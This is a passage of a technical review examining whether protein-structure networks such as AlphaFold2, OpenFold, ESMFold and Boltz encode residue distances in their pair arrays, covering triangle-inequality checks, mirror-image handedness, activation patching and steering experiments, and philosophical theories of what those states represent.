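Khire and colleagues compute two checks related to this condition at every block. The first is the three largest eigenvalues' share of the sum of all positive eigenvalues. It is 0.75 for the five equidistant residues but 1 for the impossible triangle, because it excludes negative eigenvalues. The second, called stress, measures how much the decoded distances differ from those in the reconstructed shape, so it detects both failures. The paper's statistical tests cover only the triangle inequality, which is the weaker requirement.

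### How the triangle updates work

Jumper and colleagues say they designed two kinds of update around triangles of residues because a table of pairwise relations describes a single structure only if it meets many constraints, including the triangle inequality. To update the entry for (i, j), the triangle multiplicative update goes through every third residue k. For each k, it multiplies a vector aᵢₖ, computed from the entry for (i, k), element by element with a vector bⱼₖ, computed from the entry for (j, k), and it then sums the products over all k. A second version, applied next, uses the entries for (k, i) and (k, j) instead. The two versions can differ because the pair array holds separate vectors for (i, j) and (j, i).

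Such a step could help to enforce the triangle inequality. Suppose one element of aᵢₖ equalled exp(−dᵢₖ), where dᵢₖ is the current estimate of the distance in ångströms, and the matching element of bⱼₖ equalled exp(−dⱼₖ). Their product would be exp(−(dᵢₖ + dⱼₖ)), which depends only on the length of the route from i to j through k. The shortest route would dominate the sum over k. For three routes of 9, 14 and 20 Å, the negative logarithm of the sum is 8.99, very close to the 9 Å upper limit set by the shortest route. A later nonlinear step, such as the transition that ends each block, could then reduce an estimate of 12 Å to 9 Å.

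Training could find weights that work like this, but nothing in the update requires it to.

Triangle attention uses the same three residues differently. The pair (i, j) receives a weighted average of information from the pairs (i, k), with weights

αᵢⱼₖ ∝ exp( qᵢⱼ·uᵢₖ/√d + bⱼₖ )

Here qᵢⱼ and uᵢₖ are vectors of length d computed from the entries for (i, j) and (i, k), and bⱼₖ is a single number computed from the entry for (j, k), the remaining side of the triangle. The weights sum to 1 over k. If training made bⱼₖ large for residues that are close together, the update for (i, j) would draw mostly on residues k near j. A second round does the same with pairs that share j instead of i.

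*The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a commentary published shortly after the AlphaFold2 paper, describes this as a general design lesson. Many researchers, including the commentator's own group, had tried to enforce the triangle inequality mathematically. AlphaFold2's designers instead let entries that should constrain one another exchange information easily.

AlphaFold2's output can't show whether training made the decoded distances consistent. The structure module produces coordinates, and the distances between points in space always fit together, so the output would be a possible shape even if the distances in the pair array contradicted one another. Researchers therefore have to measure consistency in the array itself.

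### Violations across OpenFold's 48 blocks

Khire and colleagues made this measurement on the distances that their four probes decoded from OpenFold's pair array, in the same 552 proteins. For each triple of residues they sorted the decoded sides so that a ≤ b ≤ c and calculated the excess

δ = max(c − a − b, 0)

Each triangle's violation is the amount by which its longest decoded side exceeds the sum of the other two, divided by the root-mean-square side length of the same triangle in OpenFold's final structure. These values are averaged over all triples, including those with no violation. For example, a triangle decoded as 4, 5 and 12 Å whose sides in the final structure are 4, 5 and 8 Å would contribute 3/5.9, or about 0.5.

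The violations rose to a peak at blocks 6 to 10, fell to a low at blocks 20 to 22, rose to a second peak at blocks 30 to 34 and then declined towards the end. All four probes showed this pattern, though it was much weaker for XGBoost, the nonlinear one. All 14 candidate peaks and lows remained statistically significant after correction for the 3,952 tests that Khire and colleagues ran. When they measured only the share of triples in violation, ignoring the size of each violation, 10 of 13 candidates remained significant.

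The first rise in violations is surprising because the distances were becoming much more accurate over the same blocks. One possible reason is that vague estimates can still be consistent with one another. A probe that guessed the average distance for every pair would make every triangle equilateral and so produce no violations, although its R² would be 0 and no protein could have that shape. A low violation score therefore means little unless accuracy is also high. At block 0, the decoded distances may reflect little more than separation along the chain. As the array gains information about particular pairs, the estimates for those pairs can start to conflict with the rest.

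Between blocks 25 and 30, consistency and accuracy both got worse for every probe. This fits the earlier finding that errors for close pairs grow between blocks 20 and 30. Lu and colleagues describe the late blocks as a single stage in which spatial information accumulates, but Khire and colleagues find two periods of improving consistency with a decline between them.

A probe's errors alone would produce some violations. An error of 1 Å is enough to break a nearly flat triangle, such as one with sides of 5, 5 and 9.5 Å, so violations would tend to rise and fall with the size of the errors even if the network did nothing to enforce the triangle inequality. To see how many violations this explains, Khire and colleagues built two null models, artificial data sets whose errors are about as large as the real ones but unrelated to one another. They sorted each protein's residue pairs into ten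 ranges of true distance. One null model replaced every error with a random draw from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the errors in its range. The other kept the actual errors but shuffled them among the pairs in the same range.

At every block and for every probe, the real decoded distances violated the triangle inequality much less than either null model did. For the shared linear probe, Khire and colleagues repeated the shuffling with 5 and 20 ranges and with ranges that also accounted for separation along the chain. The gap shrank with finer ranges but did not disappear. So the errors on the three sides of a triangle are related. For instance, if the array represents a residue as too far out, all of that residue's distances may be too long and still satisfy the inequality.

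This is good evidence that the decoded distances are more than independent estimates, but their errors could be related for reasons other than a shared shape. Residues 20 and 21 are neighbours, so the vectors for (20, 60) and (21, 60) may be similar, which would make the probe err in the same direction on both. Shuffling destroys this similarity too, so a null model that kept the errors of neighbouring pairs alike would be a harder test.

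The rise and fall across the blocks is weaker evidence. The null models showed similar trends to the real distances, although the only relations they have between the sides of a triangle are those in the true structure. The two periods of improvement could therefore mostly reflect changes in the size of the errors. Khire and colleagues say it is unclear for this reason whether the trend reflects deliberate refinement of geometry, and they call for experiments on whether particular components cause the violations to fall. Their hypothesis, based partly on bypassing those components, is that steps on the MSA array gather evolutionary evidence and triangle steps then reconcile the distances.

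### Which of two mirror images

Even perfectly consistent distances do not determine a fold's handedness, because reflecting a structure changes none of its distances. The choice of reflection does not matter. *Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors for Hetero-Chiral Protein-Peptide Interaction Design* (2026) explains that reflecting a structure in a plane and reversing the sign of all three coordinates give results that differ only by a rotation.

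Measuring handedness, or chirality, requires a quantity whose sign reverses under reflection. One example is the triple product u·(v × w), where u, v and w are the vectors for three successive steps along the chain. It is positive if the chain twists like a right-handed screw and negative if it twists the other way.

Programs that built structures from distances or contacts had to settle handedness as a separate step. *EBM-Fold* (2021) reports that without such a step, around half of the predictions scored notably lower on a measure that superposes the prediction on the true structure, as would be expected if each prediction were equally likely to be either mirror image. lDDT-Cα, a distance-based score, could not reveal the problem. The method resolved it by using the distribution of torsion angles along the Cα atoms. The method in *Recovery of Protein Structure from Contact Maps* starts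 from both mirror images and adjusts each towards helices of the correct handedness. Usually only one of the two gets there quickly. *A new method for protein structure reconstruction from NOESY distances* (2018) counts the residues whose backbone angle φ is negative, as it is for most residues in natural proteins. If positive angles outnumber negative ones, the program reflects the structure by reversing the sign of every x-coordinate.

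The last two methods rely on facts about proteins in general. Natural proteins consist of left-handed (L) amino acids, and their alpha helices are right-handed, so a full set of distances and one such rule are enough to select the correct fold. A folding network could store this rule in its weights. Under the information criterion, its activations could not carry information about the rule, because there is no uncertainty about a property that is the same for every natural protein. Activations can carry information only about handedness that varies, such as which way a particular loop turns.

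AlphaFold2's structure module fixes the handedness of each residue, because it gives the residue a rigid arrangement of backbone atoms and moves it only by shifts and rotations, which can't turn a left-handed object into a right-handed one. Training favors the correct handedness of the whole fold mainly through the frame-aligned point error (FAPE) loss, since a fold and its mirror image have the same distogram. Because FAPE is computed on the final coordinates, its use in training doesn't show whether the trunk or the structure module determines which mirror image the network produces.

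An ablation by Jumper and colleagues suggests that the trunk can choose the fold's handedness. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* reports that the network was nearly as accurate without invariant point attention, provided that recycling stayed on. In that version, the coordinates are computed from the single array for each residue separately. This step cannot work out how the residues are arranged relative to one another, so the single array must already contain a correctly handed fold. In the standard AlphaFold2, the steps after the trunk may help determine the handedness.

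Khire and colleagues' reconstructions do not show whether the trunk represents handedness, because the researchers kept whichever mirror image matched better. A direct test would be to train a probe on the trunk's arrays to predict the sign of a triple product of vectors between residues. The residues would have to come from different parts of the chain, since a probe could get the sign right within a helix just by recognising that it is a helix.

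AlphaFold3 no longer has a fixed template for each residue, because its diffusion module moves individual atoms. Its predictions for D-amino acids, the mirror images of the natural L forms, show how far it relies on the usual handedness. *Mirror-Peptidizer* cites analyses that found an average chiral error rate of 51% for peptides made of D-amino acids, no better than random guessing. *HighRes_Builder* reports that AlphaFold3 consistently predicted D-amino acids as L-amino acids, even when the input features gave the correct chirality. The two results disagree on whether the errors are random or consistently favor the L form, but in both cases the output does not follow the handedness of the input. If the correct features reach the network but do not affect where it places the atoms, then the network has the information without using it.

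Networks make similar errors with small molecules. The original AlphaFold3 paper gave a chirality violation rate of 4.4% but, as *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods* notes, did not break it down by type of molecule. Goddard and Croll (2026) report that AlphaFold3, OpenFold3 and Boltz-2 frequently predict shapes with the wrong chirality or bonds, with errors in more than half of the small molecules. The handedness of small molecules, unlike that of natural proteins, varies from one molecule to the next, so a network can't get it from a general rule in its weights.

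### Networks without triangle attention or a pair array

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold2 needed only one of its two kinds of triangle update, attention or multiplication, to reach high accuracy, although it did better with both. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* presents Pairmixer, a version of Boltz-1 whose trunk has neither triangle attention nor updates to the sequence array. Each layer consists of the two triangle multiplicative updates and a small network that transforms each pair separately. On 533 test structures, the large Pairmixer model reached the same mean lDDT as the Pairformer, 0.78, in about two thirds of the training time.

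The same study trained a Transformer with no pair updates in its trunk. Pairmixer scored better than this Transformer on lDDT, which depends on distances, in 93.7% of test complexes, but had a lower root-mean-square error after superposition in only 74.7%. The pair updates therefore helped most with the accuracy of individual distances. For antibody-target complexes, 23% of Pairmixer's predictions were acceptable, compared with 8% of the Transformer's. For RNA structures, the Transformer was slightly better.

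Pairmixer's multiplicative updates also depend on few of the third residues they sum over. Predictions hardly changed when the researchers dropped the 75% of pair entries with the smallest magnitudes from the sum, but deteriorated rapidly when they dropped more than 25% at random. Accuracy also fell substantially when the sum included only third residues within 256 positions along the chain. This is what one would expect if the useful triangles join residues that are close in space but distant in the sequence. The researchers did not test whether Pairmixer's decoded distances obey the triangle inequality, and these experiments do not measure whether the distances are consistent.

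Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed the pair array altogether. SimpleFold takes a vector for each residue from the language model ESM-2 and passes it through standard Transformer blocks, with no alignment and no triangle updates. It starts from random atom positions ε and learns to move them towards the true positions x. During training, it sees mixtures

xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

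with t between 0 and 1, and predicts the direction x − ε. An additional loss term penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms. No part of the architecture treats rotated structures alike, so Wang and colleagues rotated the training structures at random and left the network to learn the symmetry. Rotations preserve handedness, so every training example still showed the natural form. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was competitive with established networks on standard tests, and one with 100 million parameters achieved about 90% of its performance.

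SimpleFold shows that a network can predict folds without storing a vector for every pair of residues. Its working state is a set of atom positions, so the distances between them are consistent at every step, even when they are wrong. Consistency is a meaningful result only for a network like AlphaFold2, which keeps a separate entry for each pair and could hold entries that contradict one another.

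SimpleFold predicts structures without a pair array, but networks that have one may still use it, because different networks can do the same task in different ways. SimpleFold may also have relied on pair arrays indirectly, through its training data. Only about 160,000 of the roughly 9 million structures used to train its largest model came from experiments. The rest were predictions by AlphaFold2 and ESMFold, which both have a pair array and triangle updates. In each block, SimpleFold's attention layers compute a weight for every pair of residues. Researchers found contacts in the attention weights of protein language models, so SimpleFold's weights could represent pairwise geometry too, though each set of weights lasts for only one layer.

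## Whether the network uses these states as distances

A probe can show that distances can be decoded from the pair array, but not that the network's later steps use them. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the predicted structure changes as it should if the activations represented distances.

### Why decodable information may go unused

Researchers fit a linear probe to predict a property, but the network's later steps were trained for other purposes. A direction may therefore track distance only because it correlates with something else that the network uses, or because it is a by-product of an earlier step.

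Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, found a case like this in a folding network. They fitted linear probes to the trunk's single array, which holds one vector per residue, to detect whether each residue belongs to a helix, a strand or neither (coil). Then, in 97 proteins not used for fitting, they added each probe's direction to the array before the diffusion module received it. The helix direction raised the share of residues in helices by 3.9 percentage points more than a random direction of the same size. The coil direction raised the share of coil by 6.1 points. Of the residues the strand probe marked as strand, 93% were strand, but adding its direction left the amount of strand unchanged and turned some helix into coil. The result was much the same at all 13 layers where they tried it.

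Their likely explanation is that a strand forms by pairing with another strand, so the pair array carries the information needed to build it. In Boltz-1's Pairformer, the pair array updates the single array but never the reverse, so editing the single array cannot change the pair array. If so, the strand direction is like the number that no later step uses, because a probe can decode strands from it but it doesn't affect whether the network builds them.

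Removing a direction is harder to interpret than adding one. When Jedryszek and colleagues gave every residue the same average value along the helix or coil direction, the amount of helix or coil changed by at most 0.4 points. But after a similar removal, probes that can multiply activations together still recovered the labels. The information may have remained in another form, so the experiment does not show that the network can work without it.

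The properties that stand out most in a network's activations are not necessarily the ones that matter most to its behaviour. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It reported both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The paper calls a pattern of activity a representation if an observer can reliably decode the property from it and changing the pattern alters behaviour in the expected way. Distances can be reliably decoded from the late pair array, so it remains to test whether changing them there alters the network's behaviour in the expected way.

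### Transplanting hairpins and helices

Lu and colleagues ran the same set of interventions on ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. Their main method is activation patching. They ran two proteins through the network, a donor with a beta hairpin and a target with two helices joined by a short turn. During the target's run, they replaced the activations for 15 to 20 residues around the turn with the donor's activations for its hairpin. If the output has a hairpin where the two helices should be, the transplanted activations were enough to make the later steps build one. They also did the reverse, with helical donors and hairpin targets.

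They replaced only the pair array entries for which both residues lie in the chosen region. For a 16-residue region in a 106-residue protein, that is 256 of 11,236 entries. They then used DSSP, a standard program, to determine from the predicted coordinates whether the region had become a hairpin, which required two neighbouring strands of at least two residues each and a loop of at most five. With 200 targets and ten donors for each motif, they ran about 10,000 experiments.

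Lu and colleagues first replaced both arrays at all 48 blocks to test whether a transplant could work at all. About 4,000 attempts, or 40%, produced the donor's motif. In ESMFold, replacing activations in the ESM-2 language model or the structure module instead rarely produced a hairpin. Even writing the donor's amino acids into the target's sequence succeeded less often than patching the trunk, presumably because the rest of the protein still favoured helices.

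They then replaced one array at one block, using only the protein pairs for which the full transplant had worked. Patches to the sequence array worked in blocks 0 to 7, most often at block 0, where 40 to 45% succeeded. Patches to the pair array began to work at about block 25 in ESMFold and OpenFold and were most effective near block 35. An earlier study of ESMFold alone, *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), reported a success rate of around 20% for pair patches at block 35. In Boltz-1, pair patches worked across nearly the whole trunk.

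Selecting the pairs this way is reasonable for finding where a motif forms, but it makes the effects look stronger. A 20% success rate among the 40% of attempts that passed the first test is 8% of all attempts, or more if some of the excluded pairs would also have worked.

The pair patches show that the pair array influences the fold in late blocks. This influence may not come from encoded distances, because a patch copies all 128 numbers for each pair, including whatever they encode about charge or strand direction.

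### From sequence to pairs

Sequence patches stop working after the first few blocks because, by then, the network has already copied much of the relevant information into the pair array. In each block of ESMFold, the sequence array adds this to the pair array:

φᵢⱼ = [ uᵢ ⊙ vⱼ ; uᵢ − vⱼ ]

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are linear projections of the vectors for residues i and j, ⊙ multiplies them element by element, and the semicolon joins the two lists. The outer product mean has the corresponding role in OpenFold. To follow the information, Lu and colleagues measured how far a patch had moved the pair array from the target's state towards the donor's:

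α = ⟨z_patched − z_target, z_donor − z_target⟩ / ‖z_donor − z_target‖²

The value is 0 if the pair array is still the target's and 1 if it matches the donor's. After a sequence patch at block 0, the pair array became donor-like within about ten blocks and then changed only gradually. Freezing the sequence-to-pair step during those blocks prevented the shift. After a patch made directly to the pair array at block 0, the array drifted back towards the target's normal state.

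They also removed the sequence-to-pair step from 15 consecutive blocks at a time while patching the sequence at block 0. In ESMFold, almost no hairpins formed if the removed stretch began in blocks 0 to 7, and removal made no difference if it began after block 12. In Boltz-1 the corresponding limit was block 4, where its MSA module ends and the Pairformer begins. Removing the opposite pathway, from the pair array to the sequence array, had little effect wherever the removed stretch began, so the loss of hairpins was not a general result of cutting connections between the arrays.

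Part of what the early blocks copy is electric charge. Opposite charges attract, and oppositely charged side chains on facing strands help to stabilise hairpins. Lu and colleagues computed a charge direction by subtracting the average sequence vector of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones:

v = (s̄₊ − s̄₋) / ‖s̄₊ − s̄₋‖

In about 500 cases per network, three standard deviations of this direction were added to one of two neighbouring helices and subtracted from the other. This induced hairpins in all three networks, but mainly when done in early blocks.

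The direction could also capture other differences between the two groups of amino acids, such as side-chain size, but the controls make this less likely. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge, whether positive or negative, pushed them about 10 Å apart in ESMFold's early blocks, while opposite charges drew helices together. An effect of size should not depend on whether the two charges match. In proteins of up to 40 residues, once the step passed a threshold, the distance changed smoothly with step size and then levelled off. The effect was largest in OpenFold and smallest in Boltz-1, whose Pairformer has no path from the sequence array back to the pair array.

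These results show that the networks respond to charge roughly as a chemist would expect, but the networks could have learned this from how often opposite charges face each other in known hairpins. The pair array carries information about chemistry as well as distance, in proportions that change with depth, which complicates the claim that it represents geometry. A linear probe could not detect a residue's charge from the array at block 0, detected it well by about block 15 in ESMFold and OpenFold, and did somewhat worse after block 35.

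### What later steps take from the pair array

The pair array affects the rest of the network by two routes. One is the attention bias bᵢⱼ, a number that each block computes from the entry for a pair of residues and adds to the attention between them. Lu and colleagues tested how well this bias separates contacts from other pairs. In late blocks its AUROC approached 1.0 in ESMFold and reached about 0.9 in OpenFold and Boltz-1. This is better evidence than the score of a probe fitted by researchers, because the network learned the map from the array to the bias during training and uses the bias in every block.

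Changing the pair array also changes the bias. In the study of ESMFold alone, Lu and colleagues patched the pair array at block 27 and found that attention to contacts present only in the donor rose by up to 400%, while attention to contacts present only in the target fell. Removing the bias after the patch reduced hairpin formation only slightly. The network therefore uses contact information to direct attention, but this contributes little to forming the hairpin.

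The other route goes directly to the module that produces coordinates. In 600 proteins, Lu and colleagues multiplied the pair array by a factor between 0 and 2 just before this module. As the factor rose over this range, the average distance between residues in the output rose steadily, by a total of about 15 Å in ESMFold, 20 Å in OpenFold and 13 Å in Boltz-1, where most of the change came at factors below 1. Scaling the sequence array instead had almost no effect.

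They conclude that the coordinate-building steps use the pair array as a geometric signal. The result is suggestive, but an average distance doesn't show how individual pairs change. Suppose those steps recovered distances as w·z + b, as a linear probe does, with b equal to 12 Å. For a pair 7 Å apart, w·z is −5, so doubling the array gives 2 Å. For a pair 20 Å apart, w·z is 8, so doubling gives 28 Å. Scaling up should therefore move close pairs closer together and distant pairs farther apart, and the average would rise whenever it started above 12 Å. A uniform expansion would also raise the average. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the change in each pair's output distance with the change the probe predicts.

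### Scaling the pair array in AlphaFold3

Suzuki and Amagasa (2026), in *Biasing Conformational Sampling in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz‑2 via Pair Representation Scaling*, scaled the array at an earlier point, where it enters the Pairformer:

z′ᵢⱼ = (1 + β) zᵢⱼ

They used ten values of β between −0.75 and 0.75 to try to make the networks predict alternative shapes. They tested this on 86 targets, each a protein that laboratories have solved in two different shapes, and generated 250 structures per target. In AlphaFold3, the share of known shapes that at least one structure matched to within 2 Å rose from 0.60 to 0.73. The gains in Boltz-2 were smaller.

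In AlphaFold3, random noise did not reproduce the effect of scaling. When Suzuki and Amagasa added noise that changed the pair array's variance by the same amount, AlphaFold3 produced clashing atoms and matched neither shape, although Boltz-2 tolerated the noise. They followed AlphaFold3's diffusion module through its 200 denoising steps for two proteins. Without scaling, all 50 runs for each protein stayed closer to the usual shape throughout. With scaling, 40 of 50 runs for one protein and all 50 for the other ended up closer to the alternative. The pair array therefore causally affects the coordinates in AlphaFold3 as well.

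It is less clear whether the effect depends on distances. Scaling only the pairs whose distance differs between the two shapes did no better than leaving the array alone, although it might be expected to work best if each entry separately controlled the distance between two residues. The response to β also did not behave like a control for size, because the match to a known shape did not change consistently in one direction as β increased in any of the 86 cases. Scaling the array after the Pairformer, as Lu and colleagues did, made the predicted structures less varied. The two studies do not contradict each other, because one measured average distance and the other measured how many known shapes appeared, but a single multiplier evidently does more than enlarge the protein.

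Suzuki and Amagasa also found that the distogram changed with the structure. In 35 AlphaFold3 cases where scaling had improved the match, the change in predicted distances correlated with the real difference between the two shapes (median correlation 0.56, positive in 34 cases). These cases were chosen because the structure had moved in the right direction, and the distogram and the coordinates both depend on the same pair array. The correlation therefore shows that the decoded distances and the output change together, but not that the diffusion module uses those distances to place atoms.

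Experiments that stop at the distogram head provide even less evidence of use, because that head does not feed the diffusion module. In one such experiment, Feldman and Skolnick shifted AlphaFold3's final pair array by one standard deviation along its main axis of variation. This made the distogram slightly more uncertain, by 0.0044 units of entropy for accurate predictions and 0.0133 for poor ones. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) shows more clearly that the diffusion module depends on the array. It improved the predictions of several networks by averaging in pair arrays translated from other networks.

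### Steering distances

Distance steering is the closest anyone has come to testing distance itself, because it changes the pair array along one chosen direction and leaves the rest alone. For each block of each network, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear probe for Cα distance on 400 proteins and tested it on 200 others. Its R² was low at block 0 and reached about 0.9 in late blocks of all three networks. They then took target proteins with two helices and selected the residue pairs that would face each other if the region were a hairpin. For each of these pairs they moved the vector in the direction that the probe associates with shorter distances:

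z′ᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ − α ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and α is 20σ, where σ is the standard deviation of residue pairs along that direction. Lu and colleagues changed the entries for both (i, j) and (j, i) in ten consecutive blocks, aiming for the 5.5 Å distance typical of paired strands. The selected residues moved closer together and hairpins formed in all three networks, most often when the steering was applied to middle-to-late blocks. In the earlier study of ESMFold, blocks 20 to 35 worked best, and hydrogen bonds formed between the strands in up to about 40% of cases. Lu and colleagues also steered an existing hairpin towards larger distances and found that its hydrogen bonds broke. They presented this as an illustration and did not run the experiment in full.

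These results support the view that the network uses the direction the probe found, and that this direction doesn't merely correlate with distance. Unlike the strand direction in Boltz-1's single array, it has the predicted effect on the output. Decreasing the decoded distance brings residues together, and increasing it moves them apart.

However, the size of the step makes it hard to say that the altered state represents a distance of 5.5 Å. The formula subtracts the same amount from every pair, whatever its distance. Because the probe is linear, moving a vector by 20σ changes the decoded distance by 20 times the standard deviation of decoded distances. If that standard deviation is 10 Å, the step changes a decoded distance of 20 Å to −180 Å. No protein puts the array in such a state. Later blocks probably reduce the change, and the structure module can only produce possible coordinates,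 so the output still looks like a hairpin. The experiment therefore shows that a large shift towards shorter distances has the expected effect, but not that the network responds correctly to particular distances.

A calibrated version would set pairs to 6, 10 and 14 Å in turn, with steps no larger than the natural differences between pairs, and measure whether the output distances followed. This would come close to the test an abstract causal model calls for, which swaps a pair at 6 Å with a pair at 20 Å. Comparing the distance direction with random directions, using pushes of the same size, would also help, as Jedryszek and colleagues did for helices and coils. A push of 20σ in an arbitrary direction might also disrupt helices, though it is less likely to produce neatly paired strands.

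### Decodable by block 18, effective from block 25

In OpenFold, distances can be decoded at earlier blocks than those where patching reliably works. The linear probe of Khire and colleagues reached an R² of 0.83 by block 18, and the distances it decoded were good enough to reconstruct roughly the right fold. But Lu and colleagues could not reliably produce a donor's motif by patching the pair array before about block 25. If the array already held the fold, one might expect replacing part of it to change the output.

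Lu and colleagues attribute the failure of early patches to overwriting. A patch to the pair array leaves the target's sequence array unchanged, and in ESMFold and OpenFold the sequence array keeps updating the pair array in every block, which restores the target's own state. The comparison with Boltz-1 supports this explanation, since its Pairformer has no sequence-to-pair pathway and pair patches work from early on.

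One difficulty for this explanation is that sequence patches stop working by about block 8. Between blocks 8 and 25, the sequence array would have to be too weak to impose a donor's hairpin on the pair array but strong enough to undo one patched in directly. This is possible, because undoing a patch only requires restoring a state that fits the rest of the protein. Surrounding entries of the pair array may also help undo a patch. In AlphaFold3, the sequence array does not update the pair array in the Pairformer, yet Suzuki and Amagasa found that the Pairformer still partly reversed their changes to the pair array's magnitude. When Lu and colleagues also patched the pairs linking the hairpin to the rest of the chain, patches worked better in the last blocks but still became effective only at about block 25.

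Patching the pair array at block 18 and then blocking every later update from the sequence array would test whether overwriting explains the gap. If it does, the hairpin should form. Patching both arrays at block 18 would show whether they determine the motif together at a depth where neither does alone.

Some of the gap may come from what the two experiments measured. The R² at block 18 mostly reflects distant pairs, while a hairpin depends on close ones. Khire and colleagues' errors for close pairs rose after block 20 and fell again only from block 30 onward. Pair patches were most effective near block 35, so the network may settle the close distances that make a hairpin later than the overall arrangement of the chain. The probe also had to predict OpenFold's own final structure in undisturbed runs, where the sequence and pair arrays agree. It could succeed at block 18 even if the sequence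 array still held information that would decide the final structure when the two disagreed.

The gap shows that a high probe score at a given block does not guarantee that changing the array there will change the structure. The network may still use distances before block 25, since a patch that later steps undo may have had an effect in the meantime, and the attention bias already separates contacts from other pairs in the middle blocks. Even when a patch does change the structure, distance may not be the cause. In Boltz-1, pair patches succeed in early blocks, where probes for distance are still improving but charge is already decodable, so the donor's chemistry may account for much of the effect there.

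### Short motifs and strained structures

Many of the structures these interventions produced are unlike anything the networks normally predict. Lu and colleagues report that the altered structures had low pLDDT and sometimes had overlapping atoms or breaks in the chain. An inverse folding program, which proposes a sequence for a given backbone, could not find sequences that would fold into them. An intervention can therefore show how later steps handle an unnatural input without showing how they handle an ordinary one. This concern is greatest for distance steering, which used a step of 20σ, and smaller for patching, because each transplanted entry at least came from a real protein.

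Turning recycling off may also matter more than the researchers suggest. They justify it by saying their proteins are short, but the patching targets had between 100 and 400 residues. In their test on ESMFold, predictions for proteins under 100 residues settled almost completely after one extra pass, while those for longer proteins kept changing. Recycling in OpenFold and ESMFold also adds distances from the previous pass's structure to the pair array, and the patching experiments excluded this source of geometry. A patch that failed in a single pass might succeed over several, or later passes might reverse the effect of a successful one.

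The experiments also cover only helices and hairpins, in regions of 12 to 25 residues. A short loop already holds a hairpin's two strands near each other, so the network has to predict how they pair but not which distant parts of the protein meet. Most entries in a distance matrix are for pairs of residues much farther apart in the chain, including those that determine how domains pack together. Lu and colleagues point out that such contacts may depend on different mechanisms. Steering a few long-range pairs to moderate distances would be one way to test this.

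## Whether the states concern the real protein or the network's prediction

Even if the network uses a state in the pair array as a distance, that distance could be in the real protein or in the structure the network will predict. In their study of ESMFold, Lu and colleagues call the array both a "distance map" and a "geometric blueprint". A state that stands for 6 Å could describe how far apart two residues are in the protein, as a map would, and then the state is wrong if they are not 6 Å apart. It could also fix where the network will put the residues, as a blueprint would, in which case a mismatch means the network built the structure incorrectly.

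### Four candidates for the content

The state could concern at least four quantities:

- the distance between the residues in the real protein, in a cell or a test tube;
- the distance that a laboratory would report if it solved the structure by the methods behind the training set;
- the distance in the structure that the network is about to output;
- the evolutionary coupling between the two positions, meaning how strongly mutations at one depend on the amino acid at the other.

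Distances measured in the laboratory usually match the real ones, but they can differ because researchers often solve a protein's structure while the protein is bound to a partner or packed in a crystal, and the free protein may have a different shape.

Theories of content differ on which of the four the states represent. A theory based on information alone favours the output. The network computes its output coordinates from the pair array, so the array will nearly always correlate better with those coordinates than with anything outside the network.

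Theories that derive a state's function from training suggest that the states concern the solved structure, because the distogram loss compares the array with a target structure and never with the network's own coordinates. Taken literally, these theories have the odd implication that AlphaFold2's states partly concern the predictions of an earlier network, which supplied the target structures for three quarters of its final training examples. A defender could answer that those predictions were substitutes for experimental structures, which were themselves substitutes for the protein. But that answer relies on the designers' intentions, which naturalistic theories try to avoid. For Shea, the answer depends on which relation explains the network's success, and therefore on whether success means a low training loss or a structure that is true of the protein.

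Neander's emphasis on what produces a state favours the view that states in the middle blocks represent coupling, while Millikan's emphasis on what uses a state favours the view that they represent distance. Under the causal models of Geiger and colleagues, swapping states between proteins tests whether a state has the role of a distance in computing the coordinates. The test can't distinguish an estimate of where the residues are from a decision about where to put them, because the causal model predicts the same result for both.

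The choice determines when a state can be mistaken:

| Content | A state that indicates 6 Å is mistaken if |
|---|---|
| Distance in the real protein | The residues are not about 6 Å apart in the protein |
| Distance in a solved structure | A laboratory that solved the structure would not find about 6 Å |
| Distance in the output | As a forecast: later steps place the residues elsewhere. As an instruction: never, although later steps may fail to follow it |
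| Evolutionary coupling | The alignment lacks the coupling that normally goes with 6 Å |

A state can be both a description and an instruction. Millikan has argued that simple signals are often both, as when a honeybee's dance describes where nectar is and also sends other bees there. If the pair array works like this, a state can be wrong about the protein while the later steps follow it exactly, producing an ordinary prediction error.

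### Why probes and patches rarely separate the candidates

When the network predicts a protein correctly, the distance between two residues is nearly the same in the real protein, the experimental structure and the network's output, so a probe that is accurate for one is accurate for all three. Khire and colleagues trained their probes on OpenFold's own output, and only for proteins that it predicted with a TM-score above 0.7. In a protein of 106 residues, a score of 0.7 corresponds to every residue being about 2.5 Å out of place. That is roughly the typical error of a probe with an R² of 0.93 when distances have a standard deviation of 10 Å. Even for the worst predictions in their set, the probes could hardly have distinguished the predicted distances from the measured ones. Khire and colleagues used the experimental structures to score their ablations, so they could easily have fitted a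 second set of probes to those structures.

Lu and colleagues describe the target of their probe only as the Cα distance between two residues. Their probing set came from proteins with solved structures, so the distances could have come from those structures or from the networks' predictions. They judged every intervention by the structure the network then predicted. This is the right test of whether the network uses a state, but it does not show how the state relates to the real protein.

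### Testing on proteins that the network gets wrong

An experimenter could test whether the states concern the real protein or the network's prediction by using cases where the two differ. The experimenter would fit a distance probe on well-predicted proteins, where it hardly matters whether the target is the predicted or the measured distance, and then apply it to badly predicted ones. The informative pairs of residues would be those whose predicted and measured distances differ by, say, 5 Å or more. For each such pair, the experimenter would compare the distance decoded at every block with the predicted distance, the measured distance and the coupling in the alignment.

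If the decoded distance matched the experiment at some block while the output did not, the state could hardly be just a plan for the output. If the probe decoded short distances for strongly coupled pairs that are far apart in both structures, coupling would be a better candidate than distance for what the state represents. The least informative result would be a decoded distance that always matched the wrong output, because the state could then be either a plan for the output or an incorrect representation of the real protein. The test could therefore refute the view that the states concern only the output, but could not confirm that view.

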